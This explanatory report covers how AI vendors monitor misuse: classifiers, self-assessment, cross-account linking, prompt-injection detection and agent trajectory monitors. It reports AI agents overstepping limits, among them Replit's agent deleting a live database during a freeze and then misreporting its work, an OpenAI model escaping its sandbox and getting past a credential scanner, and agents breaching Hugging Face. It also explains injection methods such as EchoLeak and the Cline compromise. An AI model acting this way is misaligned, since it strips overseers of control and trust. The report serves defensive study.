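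Under another restriction, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours, and Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the release. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden filter can be narrower, but it called its decision to hide the filter "the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy also deprives the operator of complaints, since users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

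Anthropic next made its filters stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked this method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often. The model returned on 1 July.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. Staff rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology diversions by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests, but its announcement contains no recall figure. An operator who relaxes a filter should run the old and new versions on the same attacks, because diversions also fall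 when a filter misses more harmful requests.

For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic is also trying to reduce false alarms by considering how trustworthy an account appears. This could help because harmful requests should be rarer among established hospital accounts than among anonymous new ones, but a thief could exploit the trust given to a stolen account.

In December 2026 the newest model in the family, Fable 5.2, still sends many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to Opus 5, and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. It blocks outright any attempts to extract its reasoning. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

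## Finding organised misuse across accounts

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss an operation that spans thousands. Some groups split their work into pieces that look harmless separately. Others spread it over many accounts, so no single account does much, or describe it as authorised security testing. To find such groups, an operator has to combine evidence from many conversations. This analysis happens after the model has replied, so it can use slower methods than a live filter.

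### From single flags to an investigation

| Step | What the operator does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives each finished conversation a type of harm and a priority | The pieces of a divided task look harmless |
| Group | Adds up the scores for each account and organisation | Security firms and other honest users collect many flags |
| Link | Looks for accounts that share a payment card, device, network address or unusual wording | Innocent people also share offices and networks |
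| Investigate | Has staff read the conversations and compare them with outside information | Skilled staff may need days for one case |
| Ban | Closes the linked accounts | The group may return under new names |
| Share | Passes on indicators, meaning technical traces such as server addresses, to other companies and authorities | Attackers change their servers and tools |

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and recognises only 5% of a criminal group's disguised ones. A single flag is then weak evidence of misuse, but over 200 requests in a day, a harmless account would receive two flags on average and the group's account would receive ten. An alert at eight flags a day would catch the group on 79% of days and wrongly report about 1 in 1,000 equally active harmless accounts each day. If the group divides the 200 requests among 20 accounts, each receives an average of one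 flag every two days, far below the threshold. If the operator links the accounts and adds up their flags, the chance of an alert returns to 79%.

These figures assume that all harmless accounts are alike, but a security company might exceed the threshold every day. It therefore makes more sense to compare an account with its own past or with similar customers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such comparisons, for example to detect unusual spikes in activity. Anthropic also checks its own data against outside reports and watches forums where hackers meet.

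Stolen API keys make grouping harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a victim's API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting requests by account would mix theirs with the legitimate owner's, and a change in the owner's usual pattern may be the only sign of misuse.

Counting flags also fails when no single interaction is flagged. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic propose having a model summarise each interaction and then read the summaries together. One request for a friendly comment about a mayor is unremarkable, but 500 from one account, each in a different person's voice, suggest a fake campaign. However, a summary may omit the detail that connects two conversations. Sumers and colleagues called the method early research, though Anthropic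 was using it by August 2025 to look for influence operations and harmful hacking.

The bank can do something similar with simple rules. Its daily count of suspicious phone-number changes would take about 12 days to reveal an attacker who takes over one account a day. If the attacker gives every account the same new number, a search for numbers shared by three unrelated customers would find the attack on the third day. An attacker with many numbers may still use the same device for all of them.

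These methods depend on stored conversations, which a vendor doesn't have under a zero-retention contract. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a public beta from Anthropic that helps customers with such contracts find misuse spread over many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This should help an honest customer whose API key has been stolen. Its value against a dishonest customer depends on whether Anthropic also receives the alerts.

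### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude do part of the scoring. After each reply, software adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it plays no part in the rest of the conversation.

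Like a probe, the method needs little extra computing because it reuses work the model has already done. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article on the method, reports that the increase is less than 2%.

Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. Training adjusted Claude only on the assessment text, so that it would not also learn to imitate the harmful conversations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded six things:

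- a valid format
- the right decision on whether to flag
- the right category of harm
- the right subcategory
- a correct statement of whether Claude had refused
- a priority close to the teacher's

On Claude Fable 5, recall is 78% at a 1% false-positive rate and rises to 94% for high-priority conversations. Both figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier, not the share of real misuse detected. They may be too high because Claude learned the task from another Anthropic model, which may miss the same kinds of misuse as the classifier.

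Anthropic also tested the method by removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Recall in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Claude therefore seems to apply a general understanding of harm, which matters for detecting kinds of misuse that nobody has listed yet. Across four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, so a group that uses a small, cheap model may be much harder to spot.

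Every night, software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Missing a fifth of harmful conversations matters less at this stage. If a group has ten harmful conversations and Claude misses each one 22% of the time, the chance of missing all ten is less than one in a million. But this assumes the misses are independent, and a group that has found a good disguise will probably use it every time.

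Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, the method also led to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train rival models, and agents that had acted without their users' permission. The first case is better evidence of gaps in the older monitors than of an ability to catch discreet attackers, because a customer with that many violations was not hiding carefully.

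An administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction that names the software security testers have permission to test. Claude then flags only attacks on other targets, which keeps out the honest testers who would otherwise fill the list of suspects. An attacker who merely claims in the conversation to be a tester isn't exempt.

### Whether a fooled model can judge itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude may be reviewing a conversation in which someone has just fooled it. If a false story persuaded Claude to help, that story is still in its context when it writes the assessment. A small separate filter is worse at interpreting the conversation, but it took no part in it.

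The review may still work, because answering a request and judging it are different tasks, and models often help with things that they would call harmful if asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls this a lack of "metacognitive coherence" and reports that a basic prompt asking models to detect misuse worked relatively well. Anthropic replies that the assessments improve as its models do, and that self-assessment is one layer among several. O'Shei also expects companies to keep separate controls that the model can't bypass by persuasion.

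Anthropic's tests partly support the objection. As a live filter, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the successful attacks still worked. According to 凤凰网, a live block shows attackers which message gave them away, and they reword it until it passes. Anthropic therefore runs the method in the background, where attackers don't get that hint. They still learn something when Anthropic bans them, but later and without knowing which conversation led to the ban. It isn't clear from the two success rates how many attacks needed repeated attempts and how many simply fooled Claude twice, and only the first group would do worse against a hidden monitor.

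Self-assessment has two acknowledged limits. Claude can't recognise what its teacher didn't recognise, and a future model that deceives its users could also give false assessments. The method is therefore much better suited to detecting misuse by users than misbehaviour by the model itself.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

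The group used two of the disguises described above. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and hid the overall plan from Claude. A monitor that assessed each request separately might have allowed nearly all of them, even if it made no mistakes.

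The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it put out as text, a sign that it was sorting through stolen material. Volume is a useful signal because an attacker can hide it only by working more slowly or using more accounts, though a patient group can do both.

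Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one stops harm early, but the group also learns that someone has noticed.

The ten days began only after detection, so they don't include the time that detection took. Anthropic has not given a date for the group's first request. The company concedes that the cover story worked for long enough to launch the campaign, and some of Claude's work ran over several days. Several targets had already lost data by the time the investigation ended. Without a start date, nobody outside the company can tell whether its monitors took days or months to detect the campaign, which is the most useful thing to know about them.

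Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for omitting indicators that other defenders could check, and some doubted that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work by itself. Anthropic based that estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity but didn't explain the calculation. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by presenting passwords that didn't work. These doubts about how much the AI achieved do little to weaken the case for monitoring whole accounts, since even a clumsy operation got past checks on single requests.

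Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began to build systems for detecting automated attacks earlier.

### The threat reports of 2026

By September 2026, the working method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated, including people working alone. The company's September report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a group whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This time Anthropic published indicators, but they may not stay useful for long because the group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to change any that were recognised.

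Investigators could once use an operation's sophistication to help guess who was behind it, since only well-funded groups could run a complex one. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign.

OpenAI's reports show that one company may see only a small part of an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and four covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups seldom keep to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The October 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described a probably Russian group that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Vendors can't link accounts they don't host, so they can connect the parts of an operation only by sharing indicators. Google publishes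 similar reports about the misuse of Gemini.

### Misuse that stays undetected

A threat report contains only what a company has caught and chosen to publish. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. A rise in the number of cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

Larger samples have the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking over a year, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough study. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), notes that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware and similar tools. Writing such tools may be the most common use among attackers, or monitors may just recognise it more easily than other uses.

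Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which it attributes partly to their stricter safeguards. Limited access may also help explain this. Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months that the report covers, and Mythos models were open only to selected organisations. Fable's filters also passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so some attempts may appear in the older model's records.

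Outsiders sometimes find misuse as well. Ticong (2026), in *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing*, reports that the security company Rapid7 discovered a scammer who had used Claude Code on more than 100,000 phone numbers to target cryptocurrency owners. Anyone judging Anthropic's monitoring by this case would need to know whether the company was already aware of the scam.

Such cases could provide a rough estimate of recall. Suppose outsiders find 20 operations on a company's models and the company had already detected 12 of them. Its recall would be about 60%. If it had detected 90 operations in total, there would be about 150, including about 52 that neither the company nor the outsiders had found. With only 20 cases, the true recall could be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because careless groups are easier for both outsiders and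 the company to notice.

A company can get a more direct answer by hiring testers to run simulated campaigns from new accounts without warning the monitoring team. It would then know when each campaign began, so it could measure what share of the campaigns it detected and how long detection took. The second figure is missing from the 2025 case.

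## Detecting attacks hidden in the data a system reads

A criminal usually needs an account to misuse a model, and the operator can study and close that account. Prompt injection doesn't require one, because the attacker's instructions arrive in data that someone else's AI system reads. The attack then runs through an honest customer's account, so banning that account would only punish the victim.

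### Why models obey the data they read

Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into fields meant for names. Engineers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model, by contrast, receives the standing instructions, the customer's question and the uploaded document as one sequence of tokens, and computes the next token from all of them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that any part of a prompt can therefore act as an instruction, and that ordinary language has no fixed format for software to check.

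Developers can mark outside text and train a model to ignore commands inside the marks. This makes the model less likely to follow those commands, but it may still follow them. The model also can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because people ask it to fill in a form as the form directs or to do what a colleague's e-mail requests.

The danger depends on what else the system can do. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and has a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. Other kinds of harm don't require all three. The bank's chatbot replies only to the logged-in customer, which makes theft difficult, but a hidden line in an uploaded letter could still make it change that customer's phone number.

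### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mails, files and messages. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single text-only e-mail from a stranger could make Copilot send out confidential data. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. Instructions in the e-mail then led Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had retrieved into the web address of an image. The employee's program loaded the image automatically to display the answer, and this request carried the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

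Reddy and Gujral describe three protections that failed:

- A classifier was supposed to detect injected instructions, but the e-mail read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere.

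The e-mail also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers remained exposed for about four months after the report. Both companies published the details on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft stated that attackers had not accessed customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. These findings are more reassuring if Microsoft had logs of what its image-fetching service had requested, because the conversations themselves would have looked normal.

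### The altered release of Cline

In February 2026 an attack of this kind affected real users. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used another agent, Claude Code, to sort bug reports that anyone could post on their public GitHub page. Willison (2026) explains that the title of each report went straight into Claude Code's prompt. Claude Code could also run commands, so a stranger could write a title that instructed it to run them.

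The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and tried to warn Cline. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, his last e-mail, on 7 February, went unanswered. Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after Khan published his findings on 9 February. But the timeline shows that an attacker had already been posting test reports in January.

On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing key to release an altered version of Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without asking the user. Cline replaced the release and cancelled the key after about eight hours. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. Plushcap's summary of the post-mortem traces the breach to the flaw in the sorting of bug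 reports. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the impact low because OpenClaw is harmless and the script did not start it. The attacker could have used the same key to distribute a program that steals passwords.

StepSecurity's automatic monitor flagged the altered version 14 minutes after its release, but it remained available for nearly eight hours. Fast detection by an outsider protects few people unless someone at the vendor can act on it, even in the middle of the night. The fix of 9 February came too late to be enough by itself, because the stolen key still worked eight days later. After an injection, the operator has to replace every key and password that the attacker could have reached.

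### Signals to monitor

A filter can search incoming data for text that addresses a model. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found such text hidden on live websites, where it was meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. But the filter can miss text that seems to address a person, as in EchoLeak, or disguised text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on the chatbot Grok in which a web page contained encrypted instructions along with the key. A filter that scans the page finds only meaningless characters, but Grok decrypts them while summarising the page.

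Exempting well-known senders from the filter would be risky. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, used prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's anti-abuse measures and that the company says it will stop using them.

A second signal is a tool call that has nothing to do with the user's request. Sorting bug reports doesn't require installing software, so a monitor that compares each logged call with the agent's task could have caught the attack on Cline, however the attacker worded it. The same monitor would probably have missed EchoLeak, where Copilot only ran the kind of search the employee had asked for. It also misses an expected action with a wrong detail. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot to copy a new phone number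 from a letter, the call looks right even when the number is a fraudster's.

Attacks on an agent's memory are even harder to trace to their source, because an instruction stored in memory can take effect weeks later, when the document it came from is no longer in the conversation. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four successful attacks that research teams published within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory.

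The operator can also watch for data going to a new address. This can stop a theft at the last step, even if every earlier check has failed. EchoLeak got around this check by sending the data through an approved Microsoft address. An agent that browses the web contacts new addresses so often that most alerts will be false. The check also doesn't detect damage inside the system, such as deleted files.

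Finally, the operator can plant decoys, such as a fictitious customer or a password that opens nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an alert is nearly always worth investigating. But a decoy reveals only thefts that include it. If 50 of 10,000 records are decoys, a thief who copies 1,000 records at random has a more than 99% chance of taking at least one decoy, but a thief who copies 20 has only about a 10% chance. Someone who wants one particular customer's data will never touch a decoy. Decoys that look valuable are more likely to be taken, since attacks like EchoLeak target the most sensitive information available. But if the model rewords or encodes a decoy, a monitor that searches for the exact text will miss it.

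### Measured success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 reports how often injected instructions succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. In the table, "detection" means probes that check incoming data. In the browser test, it also includes a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
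|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of known attacks, no detection | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Coding, no detection | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, with detection | 200 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, with or without detection | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, no detection | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |
| Web browser, with detection | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attack success rate against the same model is 0.1% in one test and 57% in another, mainly because the attackers differ. The fixed collection contains attacks people had written against other models. The coding attacks came from an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 tries without anyone noticing. A fixed collection restricts the attacker too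 much, because a real one can invent new attacks.

The last two columns can also give very different impressions of how well detection works. In the coding test, detection cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The share of attempts better indicates how much damage a common attack would do across many users, while the count of scenarios shows what a persistent attacker could achieve against a single target.

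All the successful coding attacks without detection went through Claude Opus 4.8, the older model to which Fable's hacking filter diverts suspicious requests. The filter diverted about 64% of the requests in this test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, which was meant to prevent misuse, therefore made the product more vulnerable to injection. However, Fable 5.1 may be more vulnerable than this result suggests, because the filter could have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left it the weaker ones.

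TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for three versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions hidden in data succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, compared with about 0.05% when a user attacked one of the versions directly. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different attacks. On the fixed collection, which covers several developers' models, the best non-Anthropic model was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, so all these figures describe the late summer of 2026.

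### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time fails 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the operator would need a success rate per attempt of about 1 in 10,000.

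Real attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the last two would have been 38% and 99%. They are lower probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist nearly everything, so many of the extra attempts are wasted. In that case, the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. It can also understate that chance if the attacker learns from each failure.

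The average damage from a mass mailing does not depend on whether the assistants that read it fail independently. If an attacker sends the same e-mail to 1,000 people whose assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect ten successes on average. But if the assistants' failures are closely linked, most mailings may have no successes, and an occasional one may succeed against hundreds of assistants at once.

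Detection helps most against an attacker who tries repeatedly, even if it misses nearly every attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being noticed before it does any harm, and the operator blocks the attacker as soon as it notices an attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once then falls from 63% to about 17%. But this works only if the operator can recognise the same attacker using a new e-mail address.

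### Detection and limited permissions

Limiting what a system may do protects it even when the model obeys the attacker. If an assistant can't send anything out after reading outside text, an attacker can't steal data through it, however many wordings they try. Microsoft has developed one such method, FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as information-flow control. In such systems, ordinary software tracks where data came from and how confidential it is, and blocks actions that would break a fixed rule, without relying on the model's judgement.

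Restricting what a system can access makes it less useful. After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. If outside e-mails are excluded, Copilot can't compare the offers that suppliers have sent. The restrictions can also fail. EchoLeak got past the rule about approved image addresses. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had no access to the publishing keys, as Willison notes, but the attacker obtained one anyway.

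Detection is the only option where a task requires private data, outside text and a way to send messages, as answering customers' e-mails does. It also alerts the operator to an attack, which a silent restriction does not, and it can reveal that a restriction has failed. Its results are improving. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. With a sample of that size, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios, and attackers will look for those. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

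Operators should therefore use fixed limits for actions that are hard to undo, and rely on detection for the rest. Once the bank's chatbot has read an uploaded document, its software could prevent any change to the customer's phone number in that conversation until the customer enters a code sent to the old number. A hidden instruction to change the number would then fail even if the chatbot followed it. The chatbot could still block a card without requiring a code, since staff can reverse a mistaken block within minutes, while a delay in blocking a stolen card costs money.

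## Monitoring agents that take actions

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its customers. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), it did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems.

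The freeze depended on the agent obeying an instruction, because the agent could still run commands on the live database. Lemkin had given that instruction eleven times, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

The agent also gave false information about its work, including fabricated test results, fake data and an incorrect claim that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". A model's explanation of its past actions is newly generated text and may not match what happened, so investigators need the command log. Much of the public account of this incident comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers.

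Replit did have backups. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, which also reverses database changes. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to block the agent from live systems. Restricting access was the right remedy, because an agent that ignores its instructions still can't use access it doesn't have. A monitor that checked each command before it ran could also have prevented the deletion, since deleting a live database during a freeze is easy to recognise as wrong. Agents that work for hours can fail in ways that are much harder to recognise.

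### When to review an agent's work

An agent's bad decision can take effect within a second, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until somebody follows it. The AI Security Institute notes that the potential harm grows with the agent's access. Agents also produce much longer records than chatbots, because an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes on a task, can run to thousands of commands and results.

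| Review | What the monitor reads | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action, before it runs | The proposed action and some context | That action | Can't tell where a series of acceptable steps is leading |
| Trajectory, while the agent works | Every step so far | The rest of the task | Harm done between two reviews |
| Session, after it ends | The full record, sometimes with the user's reaction | A repetition | Too late for the case under review |

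Reviewing every action causes too many interruptions. Suppose the bank gives its programmers an agent that takes 300 actions in a typical session, and a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions. Only about 5% of harmless sessions (0.99³⁰⁰) would finish without a false alarm. To raise this to 95%, the bank would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,800. But if the monitor checked only the three actions per session that are hard to undo, a 1% rate would interrupt just 3% of harmless sessions.

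Trajectory review can add up evidence that is too weak to justify an alert by itself. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

where each *r* is how many times as likely a step is in a bad session as in a normal one. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 goes wrong, and looking for a password file is twice as common in those sessions. One such step raises the probability only to about 2 in 10,000. Ten steps of this strength multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9%, enough for a person to take a look. The rule assumes that the steps are independent. An agent that has searched for one password file will probably search for another, so the real increase is smaller.

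Because the record is long, operators have to compromise between limiting computation and catching problems quickly. A monitor that rereads the entire record after each of 1,000 steps processes about 500,000 steps in total. Rereading it every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but at ten seconds a step, the agent then works for about eight minutes between reviews. A deletion takes far less time, so operators need a separate check on irreversible actions.

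Review after a session ends has no deadline and can be used to look for failures that nobody has listed in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find such failures from users' responses. A later review can still miss cases. The AI Security Institute used examples that staff had identified by hand to test a monitor for cheating, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

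### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write code for its staff. After an agent acts, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads everything the agent saw and did, along with its written reasoning. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

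SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in the first five months, about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions of trajectories triggered moderate alerts. Many of those were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden plan. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the moderate alerts amount to at most about 1 in 20,000.

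This is the rate of alerts, and the rate of misbehaviour may be higher. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they notice, so these cases were probably easier to detect. The monitor raised no top-level alerts, but it could have missed cases that warranted one. If it caught half of such cases, it would have a 3% chance of missing all of them if there were five, and a 50% chance if there were only one.

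As with Claude's self-assessment, the monitor could share the blind spots of the agents it checks, or conceal their misbehaviour. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. It also argues that most of the misbehaviour it sees comes from agents being too eager to finish the task, which a capable monitor has no obvious motive to conceal.

### The long-running model

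OpenAI had to pause internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on this part. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it and used the idea. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the later entries that built on it.

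In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. It openly stated its purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user, so a monitor reading the whole trajectory had ample evidence of what it was trying to do.

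OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review the agent's actions. If the alert is false, the user lets the work continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It gave no recall figure, and a model does not always repeat its earlier mistake when a task is replayed.

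I would not have put all the missed actions in the lowest class. In one case, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did no harm because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. It is safer to grade an action by what it would have done if it had worked, because grading by outcome will underrate actions that failed by luck.

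On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. The same day, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server.

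OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the agents looked for solutions online instead of solving the tasks as intended. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server, which they also used as a message board to leave each other notes, tools and stolen credentials.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team notices an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still don't grasp its significance in early July |
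| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and staff find that agents have administrator access | Staff rebuild the server; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | A security tool reports unusual activity | OpenAI stops the tests and links the activity to Hugging Face |

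The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a daily review of the logs could have come too late. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

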